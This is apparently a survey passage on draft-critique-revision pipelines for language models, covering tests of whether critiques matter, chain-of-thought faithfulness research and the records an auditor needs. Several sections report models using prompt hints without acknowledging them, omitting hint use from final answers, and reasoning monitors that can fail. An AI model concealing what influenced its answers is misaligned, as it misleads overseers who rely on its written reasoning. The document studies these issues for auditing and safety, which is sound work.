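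Anthropic kept the critiques for its main results because they "may provide more transparency into the model's reasoning process". The researchers also thought critiques might help models find subtler harms. Their own results cast some doubt on the first reason. If a critique is inaccurate and the model would have written an equally harmless revision without it, someone who reads it as the reason for the revision will be misled. But similar average scores do not prove that the critiques had no effect, because two revisions can be equally harmless and still say different things.

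Saunders and colleagues made a similar comparison with summaries. They trained one model to improve answers both directly and in response to a critique. Revisions based on critiques appeared to beat direct revisions only when the program generated several critiques and used the one the model scored as most helpful, which takes extra computation. Generating eight direct revisions and selecting the one the model scored highest was simpler and seemed to work at least as well. Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision, and the researchers describe the results as somewhat noisy.

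Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, report that the largest models in both studies did better without their own critiques. This overstates the evidence, since Anthropic found almost no difference and Saunders and colleagues found only a possible advantage. But their own experiment is a good example of the generic-request test. GPT-3 had tried to put lists of words in alphabetical order, and the researchers had it revise the same drafts after different kinds of feedback:

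| Feedback to GPT-3 | Lists in exactly the right order |
|---|---|
| None (the drafts) | 63.7% |
| "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| Critic trained to raise GPT-3's final score | 66.1% |
| Critic trained only on artificial mistakes | 38.9% |
| True critiques | 75.9% |

GPT-3 evidently responded to the content of the critiques, since true critiques raised accuracy by 10 points over the generic request and the worse critic lowered it by 27. But the best trained critic's text was no more useful on average than a request to improve. It beat the generic request by 0.2 points, or about two lists in a test set of 1,000, so comparing only those two rows would not show that GPT-3 used the critiques.

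Some of the advantage of true critiques probably comes from drafts that were already correct. When a list was in order, the true critique included that information, which may have made GPT-3 more likely to leave the list unchanged. The generic request didn't include it. When the researchers repeated that request over several rounds, GPT-3 occasionally scrambled correct lists and didn't fix any more of the incorrect ones.

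The content of the critique mattered more when GPT-3 had to plan everyday tasks, such as putting soap in a dishwasher. The revised plans received a score out of 100 for how many words they shared with a reference plan. They scored 15.8 after the generic request, 22.1 after critiques from the trained critic and 40.7 after human critiques. The human critiques suggested a fix, which GPT-3 could copy into the plan.

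Bilal and colleagues also tested their pipeline without its critic. In both versions, the model worked on eight separate solutions for four rounds, and the final answer was the one that most solutions reached. The researchers compared the versions on five mathematics benchmarks with two models. The critic raised accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons and left it unchanged in the other.

Most of these differences are very small. On the two AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each, the critic added at most two right answers. On MATH-500, the differences are 6 problems for the larger model (80.4% to 81.6%) and 12 for the smaller one (55.6% to 58.0%). The researchers give no margins of error. Nine results pointing the same way are better evidence than any one of them, but they all come from the same two models.

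On MATH-500, a vote among eight of the smaller model's unrevised solutions was right 29.4% of the time. Rewriting without critiques raised this to 55.6%, and critiques added another 2.4 points, so more than 90% of the improvement came from the rest of the pipeline. Bilal and colleagues argue that the critiques provide useful feedback "rather than merely increasing the token budget", but their test can't separate these explanations because the version without a critic makes fewer model calls and generates less text. A fairer test would keep the extra call but replace the critique with a generic request or a critique of another problem.

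### What if the feedback is always right?

When a revision fails, the critique may have been wrong or the reviser may have mishandled it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ruled out the first possibility in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by replacing the critic with an ordinary program that checks a text against fixed rules and correctly reports every violation. The same rules determine whether the final text succeeds.

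The study used three kinds of writing task:

- **Exact length:** the text must have a given number of words and keep certain phrases. The report gives the current and target word counts, how many words to add or remove, and any missing phrases.
- **Lexical:** certain words must appear, sometimes in a particular position or at the end of a particular sentence.
- **Compositional:** the text must have a given number of sentences and also avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length limit.

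The researchers tested 19 models on 480 tasks of each kind, making 27,360 runs. Each model wrote its own first draft and could revise it up to eight times. These are the success rates for six of the models:

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
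| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

The two strongest models nearly always succeeded, so the study's title describes the weaker models better. The success rates also include first drafts that already satisfied every rule, so not all the successes were due to the feedback. Among the weaker models, size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B did much better than Qwen3 32B, which has about four times as many parameters.

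#### The same drafts with different revisers

Better first drafts don't explain Llama's lead. The researchers gave different revisers the same drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. When revising Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama succeeded on 84.6% of tasks and Qwen3 14B on 15.8%. In six such comparisons with three other models, Llama's lead ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points. Llama also did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

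#### The same drafts with different feedback

The researchers then kept each draft fixed and varied how many words the feedback told the model to add or remove. For each model, they drew a response curve:

g(c) = the median change in word count when the feedback requests a change of c words

A reviser that always makes the requested change has g(c) = c. The researchers estimated the curves for ten models on 24 texts and checked them on 48 others. Each model's curves from the two sets had a rank correlation above 0.85, so the patterns did not depend on the particular texts used.

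The models failed in different ways. For every request tested between removing 10 words and adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero words. Qwen3 32B sometimes removed too many words when told to cut and added too few when told to expand. Before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B barely changed the length for a range of deletion requests. Tuning largely fixed this in Llama. In Qwen3 8B, it led to fewer edits that made the error larger, but more that left the word count unchanged.

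These curves are more informative than a test that only removes a critique, because a developer can compare the size of each edit with the size of the request. However, the target in the task changed along with the report, so the curves do not show how much the report added to the effect of the target alone.

The curves also help predict the models' edits in ordinary runs. Using each model's own curve instead of one shared curve reduced the average prediction error by 1.91 words, or 11%. But a model with a good curve can still fail exact-length tasks, where an edit of roughly the right size is not enough. Gemma 2 9B followed the requests fairly closely in both directions but completed only 29.6% of these tasks.

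#### Revisers that repeat themselves

In most failed runs, the model returned a text identical to one of its earlier drafts. This happened in 84.8% of failures on exact-length tasks, 78.7% on lexical tasks and 90.2% on compositional tasks. The last three drafts were identical in 55.4%, 48.9% and 71.2% of failures, respectively. Anyone reading the trace of such a run would see a correct report followed by an unchanged draft several times.

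On exact-length tasks, repetition in the first four revisions also predicted failure in the next four. After adjusting for the size of the remaining error and other differences, the researchers estimated that the odds of later success with constant repetition were about 5% of the odds with no repetition. They call this a predictive association because whatever makes a task hard for a model could cause both the repetition and the failure.

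### Does the earlier conversation also affect the revision?

The models in this study could see their earlier drafts and the reports on them, as well as the current ones. To test whether this history kept the models stuck, Jiang and colleagues took exact-length runs in which a model had begun to repeat itself. They continued each run with and without the earlier dialogue, keeping the task, current draft and current report the same.

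| Change after removing the earlier dialogue | Llama 3.1 8B (83 cases) | GLM-4 9B (120 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft breaks the repetition | +42.2 points | +49.2 points |
| Next edit goes in the right direction | +32.5 points | +25.0 points |
| Run eventually succeeds | +10.8 points, to 21.7% | +5.0 points, to 8.3% |

The earlier dialogue clearly affected the next revision, but most runs still failed without it. The effect was also inconsistent across lexical and compositional tasks with three other models, where removing the dialogue changed how often the models broke the repetition by −60.6 to +36.0 points. Final success changed by −1.4 to +6.2 points, excluding one combination with only 11 cases.

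A developer testing a critique should therefore keep the earlier dialogue the same in every version. Otherwise, the measured effect could come from the dialogue instead of the critique.

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee et al., 2025) also reports signs that old text interferes with revision. Another model, GPT-5-mini, wrote a correction directly into the draft. In one version, the program sent the corrected draft to the reviser in a new message after the full dialogue. In the other, the reviser continued writing from the correction, without the old dialogue. After nine rounds of feedback, the second version had solved more problems in all four comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 92.8% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 85.8% for the first version, and 69.1% of graduate-level science questions, compared with 61.1%. The two versions also differ in how the reviser resumes writing,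 so the old dialogue may account for only part of the gap.

#### Giving the critic a fresh session

The drafting conversation can also influence a critic. Suppose a user and a model spend an hour agreeing on how a piece of software should work, and the model then reviews its code in the same conversation. If it approves a faulty function, it may have misread the code, or it may have relied on an assumption from the discussion. A reader can't tell which happened from a trace that contains only the code and the review.

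A critic in a fresh session receives only the finished work and the review instructions. Its objections must come from those texts and the model itself, which makes the critique easier to investigate. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether it also makes the critique more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The F1 score combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the review found:

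| What the reviewer could see | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The work only, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The whole drafting conversation | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and a first review | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same conversation (p = 0.004). Its advantage over a single review in that conversation was small and could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives, but that result came from the first of three runs. The fresh session scored 37.2% in that run, then 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two.

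Song withdrew the broader claim after checking the saved records. The records did not contain the model's raw output, because the session running the experiment had copied the findings into separate files. For one run of the single review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's own text and excluded the run. With that run included, all three comparisons would have been statistically significant.

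Even the comparison with a second review doesn't isolate the conversation's influence, because the reviews in fresh sessions were in English and those in the original conversation were in Korean. The program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean descriptions, which may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage. The study also covers only one model, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

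The evidence that a fresh session improves accuracy is therefore limited. A fresh session is still useful for tracing causes, regardless of these scores, because the reviewer cannot be influenced by a conversation it never receives. But the reviewer may lack information it needs, such as the user's question. In Song's test, adding the original request did not help, perhaps because reviewers could find many of the planted errors without it.

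Using a fresh critic also does not isolate the reviser from the drafting history. Song's method allows the critic's findings to go back into the original conversation for correction, where the reviser would see all of that history alongside the critique. A developer would have to keep the history fixed to measure what the critique contributed.

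## What does the text of each stage leave out about how the model reached it?

The trace doesn't show which parts of a critic's prompt determined its verdict, even when the critic runs in a fresh session and the developer can read the whole prompt.

Suppose the person asking about the theatre tickets adds, "My friend got £36." The right answer is £28. The drafter answers £36, and the critic writes out arithmetic that includes the programme at full price, then approves the draft. The critic's text could be identical whether it made the same mistake as the drafter or settled on £36 because of the friend's answer and wrote arithmetic to fit.

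Adding more stages would not remove this problem. If one call calculated the price and another compared it with the draft, the trace would contain the calculated price as a separate text, but it still would not contain the computation inside either call.

Rerunning the reviser with different critiques shows whether a critique affected the next stage, but not why the critic wrote it. The critique's text explains that only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the verdict. A faithful explanation doesn't have to be correct, so one with bad arithmetic is faithful if the model really reached its answer that way. A flawless derivation is unfaithful if the user mentioned a friend's answer and the model copied it.

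### Two ways to test written reasoning

Researchers can't easily compare a model's written reasoning with the computation behind it, so they usually change something and check whether the answer changes too. Most of these tests concern chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer in a single call.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the reasoning itself. They saved a model's reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, then had the model answer again after one of four edits:

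- They cut the reasoning short after a given sentence.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had a model that could not see the question reword the beginning, then let the original model continue.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.

In one question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning. The model then got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so the edit affected its answer. The researchers present this as an example of the model choosing the nearest option, although 7.2% was slightly nearer.

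The model relied on its reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without reasoning, the model could already answer 82% to 96% of the science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it may have relied on the text mainly when it needed to. A set of logic questions was an exception, since reasoning often changed the answers but raised accuracy by only about a percentage point.

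Putting dots in place of the written reasoning did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the model wasn't using the extra length for unwritten computation. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, so its benefit probably didn't depend on information hidden in the phrasing. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that a more capable model can more often predict the answer confidently before it writes anything.

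Lanham and colleagues treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model didn't need the text, but the text could still describe how the model reached the answer. If the answer changes, the text had some influence, but something the text doesn't mention might have influenced the answer too. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a related objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure the consistency of a model's outputs, not how the model works inside.

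The second kind of test, introduced by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, leaves the reasoning alone and puts a hint in the prompt. In one version, every worked example in the prompt had the answer A. In another, the user suggested an answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first version lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in Turpin's study, and that the models' reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a test of a simple causal picture, in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. That picture is incomplete if a hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it.

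### How often do models mention a hint they used?

Later studies express the result of a hint test as a rate:

faithfulness rate = switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested whether models trained to write long reasoning before they answer acknowledge a hint in the prompt. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extended the test to 12 open-weight models, reports those figures as 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

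Young gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference between models.

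Young also used a second method, which searched the reasoning for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two methods often disagreed. These are the results for the five hints that added text to the prompt:

| What the hint claimed | Claude as judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
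| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the disagreement probably arises because a model can mention a hint without relying on it. A model might write that a professor favours B, then argue for B on other grounds. The keyword search counted this as faithful, while Claude had to decide whether the argument relied on the professor's opinion. The method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B comes first with keywords and a panel (98.9%) but seventh with Claude as judge (68.3%).

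A model given the hint about an earlier conversation is in a similar position to a critic that reviews its own draft in the same session. Models were the least likely to acknowledge this hint, at least according to Claude, though it also changed relatively few answers. A developer who suspects that a critic approved a draft because the same model had written it probably can't rely on the critique to confirm this.

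The choice of judge may also explain part of Anthropic's lower figures. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, used an automated research system to repeat the experiment on thirty models. With Claude 3 Opus as judge, DeepSeek-R1's rate came close to Anthropic's published number. With the newer Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, the same transcripts appeared much more faithful. Without an answer key, we can't tell which judge was right. The post's author also couldn't reproduce how often DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints, and is about 85% confident in the post's basic conclusions.

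In the replication, all thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points. Excluding questions the models could sometimes solve without help reduced the median gap to 19 points. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Since all of Young's hints were wrong, his rates may overstate how often models acknowledge correct hints.

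When a developer tests a critic on questions with known answers, a bug might put the answer key into the critic's prompt. The critic may then write what looks like an independent derivation of the right answer, with little sign of the leak, and the developer would overestimate its skill. The developer could find the leaked answer in the complete prompt.

### What reasoning do developers receive?

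A reasoning model produces two texts, the reasoning and the final answer. Young checked both for keywords that refer to the hint. On average, these keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers.

Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and avoid mentioning it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt called for a single multiple-choice answer, so the models had little reason to discuss anything else. Whatever the cause, a pipeline that saves only each stage's final text would lose most of the models' acknowledgements of the hint. If a critic returns a one-line verdict after several paragraphs of reasoning, the developer should save the reasoning too, when the provider supplies it.

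Many providers no longer return a model's full reasoning. Developers can generally get it from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1. In its replication, Redwood Research also had the full reasoning from older Claude models, but it received only summaries from newer ones, such as Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, and from every GPT and Gemini model in the test.

A summary makes an omission harder to interpret. The replication found that GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, but this result is based on summaries of their reasoning. The model may have left the hint out of its reasoning, or the summary may have left out a sentence about it. A developer who sees only the summary can't tell which happened.

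The developer can instead instruct the critic to list its checks in the critique, which the program receives in full. A reader can then verify specific claims, such as the price of the programme. The list may still not be a faithful account of how the critic reached its verdict, and Young found the fewest acknowledgements in final answers.

### Can incomplete reasoning still be informative?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating written reasoning as an explanation of a model's output. The paper estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher in medical AI, at 16 of 42 papers. A doctor who reads a plausible chain of thought may believe it gives the reasons for a recommendation, when the recommendation actually depended on something the text never mentions.

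METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) accepts that the text can omit or misstate reasons but tests a narrower use for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats written reasoning as a scratchpad. If a model has to write something down to complete a task, the text should contain evidence of how it did the task, even if it isn't a full or honest account.

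The researchers took mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. When the model then got the problem right, they could be fairly sure it had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be decoded, such as a note giving the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. They also measured how often the model could decode each clue without writing any reasoning.

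Of 21,272 runs in which the model used a clue that it could not decode without written reasoning, METR found only three where the text plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for decoding it. This standard is generous. In METR's illustration, a model that writes out the calculation from the clue passes even if it claims to have seen the multiplication in a dream. Under a stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models often failed even on complex clues.

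METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the reasoning but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. These are strong results, but if only one run in 100 used a clue, about four-fifths of o3's alarms would be false.

The models in these runs used clues so often because METR wrote a prompt to make them do so. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. The prompt might also have made models write about the clues more openly. METR made modest attempts to encourage concealment with other prompts and reports that the findings held.

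The hint studies and METR's results are compatible. A model can adopt the figure in "My friend got £36" without writing anything down, so a critique that doesn't mention the friend is poor evidence that the remark had no effect. If the critic had to work through ten ticket prices to reach its verdict, its written reasoning would probably show some of that work. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a long calculation than of the absence of a simple influence.

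*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that hint tests set too high a standard, because they depend on the assumption that a model's internal computation can be written out neatly as a series of steps. If that assumption is wrong, an explanation that omits the hint is not necessarily misleading. But the objection also weakens the case for reading the text as a complete explanation, since no list of steps could then include everything that mattered.

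Some researchers are trying to examine the computation more directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the internal features that matter when a model answers immediately with those that matter after it has written its reasoning. The paper presents this comparison as a new way to measure faithfulness, but does not claim to settle whether models are faithful. The method requires access to the model's internals.

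Training could change how much readers can learn from a model's written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that rewarding models only for correct answers during training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including several OpenAI researchers, called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful than GPT-5.6 Sol's for detecting problematic behaviour.

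### Does a critic write down every flaw it can detect?

A critique can also omit a flaw that the same model would have detected if asked differently. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 by comparing a model's ability to judge whether an answer had any flaws, by giving a probability for "yes", with its ability to write a critique that pointed out a particular flaw.

These abilities produce different kinds of output, so the researchers used each one to choose between two answers to the same question:

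1. For the yes-or-no judgement, they chose the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed.
2. For the critiques, the model criticised both answers. People judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious flaw.

They then compared the quality of the chosen answers:

gap = quality when choosing by judgement − quality when choosing by critique

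A positive gap means that the model's judgements contained useful information missing from its critiques. The gap was positive for summaries and for a logic task in which the model had to make a set of conditions true. It was negative for six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, where the critiques were a better guide than the judgements.

The result for summaries was positive even though the method favoured the critiques. A person checked each critique and could discard an invalid objection, but nobody checked the yes-or-no judgements. As the models became more capable, their critiques improved, but the gap stayed about the same size.

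A positive gap could have causes other than the model identifying a specific flaw and failing to report it. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tended to be poor, and judge a summary flawed without locating anything wrong with it. The people who rated the summaries also missed some flaws, which makes the measurement less certain. The models date from 2022, so the size of the gap could be very different in current models.

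An empty critique and a judgement that the draft is sound are separate pieces of evidence. A developer can collect both by asking the model, in a second call, only whether the draft contains an error. If the critique is empty but the second call reports a probable error, the draft is worth checking again. Where the provider supplies word probabilities, the program can save the probability of "yes" instead of just the yes-or-no answer.

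#### What an approval is worth

A critic that finds nothing wrong provides evidence only to the extent that it would have objected to a wrong draft. Tanveer's test of three critics on the same 100 mathematics drafts gives enough data to calculate this. Before any critique, 52 of the drafts were right. These are the drafts each critic approved:

| Critic | Right drafts approved | Wrong drafts approved | Share of approved drafts that were right |
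|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 34 | 7 | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51 | 21 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 46 | 53% |

Llama's approval was almost no evidence that a draft was right, since it raised the chance only from 52% to 53%. Approval from self-review was the most informative, because self-review rejected so many drafts that the ones it passed were more likely to be right.

A developer can't tell any of this from the wording of an approval, since even Llama could confidently endorse a wrong answer. The best approvals in this test were still wrong about one time in six. To interpret "no errors found", a developer has to know how often that critic misses errors on similar questions.

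### Do separate calls make the reasoning more faithful?

Splitting a task into separate calls can limit what influences the computation in each call, though it doesn't expose that computation. Radhakrishnan et al. tested this by having a model break a question into sub-questions. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, the model asks when each band formed. It answers each sub-question in a separate call that contains neither the original question nor the other sub-questions. A final call receives the original question and all the sub-answers (here, 1996 and 2004) and gives the answer.

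The researchers compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered the sub-questions in one call. They used 1,200 questions from four benchmarks:

| Result | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one call | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
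| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude that separate calls produce the most faithful reasoning. The table suggests that the question-and-answer format accounted for most of the increased sensitivity to planted mistakes, since most of the increase also appeared when everything stayed in one call. Separating the calls added only about 5 points. But the format alone made the model more vulnerable to a user's wrong suggestion, and separating the calls made it much less vulnerable.

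The second effect occurs because the calls that answer the sub-questions never receive the user's suggestion, so it can't affect them unless a sub-question includes it. The final call does receive the suggestion, which may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points.

The separation lowered accuracy by about 4 points compared with the chain of thought. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that could not be answered without the original context, much as later pipelines lost accuracy when a stage was not given the original problem. The study covers only one model from 2023, and it measures how strongly the final answer depends on the written steps, not how the model produced each step. When a call returns 1996, for example, a reader can't tell from the trace whether the model recalled the date reliably or guessed it.

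A draft, critique and revision pipeline doesn't get this protection automatically, because its stages usually all receive the user's full message. In the theatre example, the developer could remove "My friend got £36" from the critic's prompt, but the critic would still see £36 in the draft, so the remark could influence the verdict indirectly. A stricter design would have another call solve the problem without the remark or the draft, and have the program compare the two answers. If that call also returned £36, the developer could rule out the friend's answer as the source of the second £36 and look for a mistake about the price of the programme.

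## What must be recorded before an outsider can audit the pipeline?

A developer who doubts a critique can rerun the stage or add another call to check it. An outside auditor often arrives months later, when the developer may have rewritten the prompts and the provider may have retired the model. The auditor then depends on what the program saved during the run.

Suppose a customer complains that the theatre assistant quoted £36 for an order that costs £28. These records would help an auditor find out what happened:

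| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Complete input of every stage | Did the critic and the reviser receive the question, the draft and the critique? |
| Unedited output of every stage | What did each model write before the program extracted anything from it? |
| Versions of the prompt templates and code | Did this run use the instructions that the operator claims to use? |
| Model requested and model that replied | Which model wrote each text? |
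| Temperature, random seed and output limit | How much could chance have affected the text, and how long could it be? |
| Stop reason and token counts | Did the model finish, or did something cut it off? |
| Verdict the program used and where it came from | Did the critic approve the draft, or did the program assume so? |
| Errors and retries | Did the program discard other attempts before it kept this one? |
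| Delivered text and the stage that wrote it | What did the customer receive? |

### Inputs, versions and retries

A saved draft doesn't show how much of it the critic received. In Tanveer's test of three critics, the program passed on only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, with a note that it had omitted earlier steps. An auditor who compared the full draft with the critique might blame the critic for missing a mistake that was never in its prompt. Chen and colleagues' finding that inputs make faulty steps easier to locate also supports recording what the critic received.

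The model's name can also be ambiguous. A developer can request a model by a general name, such as gpt-4o, which the provider can later point to a newer version, or by a dated name that refers to one fixed version. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, show how hard it can be to explain a changed result afterwards. Their pipeline, ARGUS, checks whether an economics study reports enough evidence for its claims about cause and effect. They tested it on 11 versions of an invented study, each with one planted flaw, and compared it with a single call to the same model:

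| Flaws found, of 11 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARGUS | 11 | 8 |
| Single call | 5 | 9 |

The researchers used the same code in June and July, but the single call went from far behind to slightly ahead. In July, they tried gpt-4o under both its general name and a dated version name, and neither reproduced the June scores. They write that their records do not establish the cause, and they report the July results. Saving every prompt, every output and the model version that produced it would at least have narrowed the possible causes.

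Developers cannot always choose the sampling settings. Claude Opus 4.8 rejects an explicit temperature, so ARGUS ran it at the provider's default. A program should record "default" in such cases, because a blank field could also mean that nobody saved the value.

A trace that omits retries can make a critic look more reliable than it is. For example, a critic might approve a certain wrong draft 20% of the time, and a program might call it up to five times until it approves. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A trace that keeps only the last call would often show one approval and none of the earlier objections.

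Failed calls also need to be recorded because omitting them can bias statistics. Nilayam and colleagues tried to include Microsoft's Phi-4 in their study of changed answers, but the hosting service's content filter rejected some requests in later rounds, and 23% of the records were missing as a result. The remaining records over-represented questions that did not trigger the filter, so the researchers left the model out of their main analysis. An auditor who received only those records could not have noticed the bias.

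The last text in the trace may not be what the user received. The pipeline studied by Yang and colleagues, for instance, once submitted an old answer after the reviewer had written a corrected one. Code that runs after the last stage may also shorten or block an answer. The program should therefore save the delivered text separately.

### When an empty review counts as approval

In Tanveer's first run, the mid-tier critic, gpt-oss-20b, returned nothing for 29% of the problems because its provider's limit of 8,000 tokens a minute cut the reviews off. The program treated any empty or unreadable review as an acceptance and passed the draft on.

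Keeping the draft is a reasonable way for a program to handle a missing review. The trouble is that a log holding only verdicts would contain the same word for quite different events:

| Event | Verdict-only log | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| The critic found no error | ACCEPT | A review that ends normally and contains the verdict |
| The rate limit cut off the review | ACCEPT | Empty text, and a verdict supplied by the program |
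| The critic objected in a format the program could not read | ACCEPT | An objection, a parsing failure and a verdict supplied by the program |

Someone who saw only the verdicts might conclude that gpt-oss-20b was a lenient critic, or that the drafts were better than they were. They would then try a stricter prompt or a different model, but neither would raise the provider's limit.

Tanveer noticed the problem because the program flagged unreadable reviews. The fix was to shorten the critics' input, by cutting the solutions and removing some formatting instructions, and then regenerate every review. This lowered gpt-oss-20b's failure rate to 16%. All the published results come from the second run, but even there the failures leave the critic's quality very uncertain.

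The critic appeared to approve 72 of the 100 drafts, 51 right and 21 wrong. Sixteen of those approvals came from the default, so the critic itself approved only 56. The published totals do not show which drafts lost their reviews, but they set limits:

| | If all 16 drafts were right | If all 16 drafts were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine approvals that were correct | 35 of 56 (63%) | 51 of 56 (91%) |
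| Wrong drafts rejected, among completed reviews | 27 of 48 (56%) | 27 of 32 (84%) |

A genuine approval from gpt-oss-20b could have been anywhere from much weaker to stronger evidence than one from self-review, whose approvals were right 83% of the time. At the stronger end of that range, the critic also caught errors about as often as self-review did. Tanveer's logs of individual calls would be enough to determine where in the range it fell, but a list of verdicts would not.

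The same problem is starker with the weakest critic, Llama-3.1-8B, which returned mostly empty text with the original prompts. With the shorter prompts, it wrote fluent, hedged reviews and accepted almost everything. A log that recorded only verdicts would be full of acceptances in both cases, even though the critic had mostly written nothing in the first.

ARGUS handles missing evidence better. If its search finds no relevant passage in a paper, the program records "unknown" and skips the judgement. This happened in about 40% of the assessments on 26 real papers. A default of "low risk" would have made every failed search look like evidence of low risk.

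Even an explicit rating is hard to audit without a record of the evidence behind it. In a pilot on five papers, Zhang and colleagues recorded how relevant the retrieved passages were. ARGUS gave 25 "high risk" ratings, and 20 of them rested on passages that were only partly relevant. In 19 of those 20, the model gave missing evidence as its reason. The paper may have lacked the evidence, or the search may have failed to find it, and a reader who saw only "high risk" would not know to check.

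### What do tracing tools save by default?

Developers rarely build all this from nothing. Many use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording how software runs. It calls the record of one operation a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a call to a model, including these:

| Status | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider |
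| Required where they apply | Model requested, seed, type of error, conversation identifier |
| Recommended | Model that replied, temperature, output limit, stop reasons, token counts |
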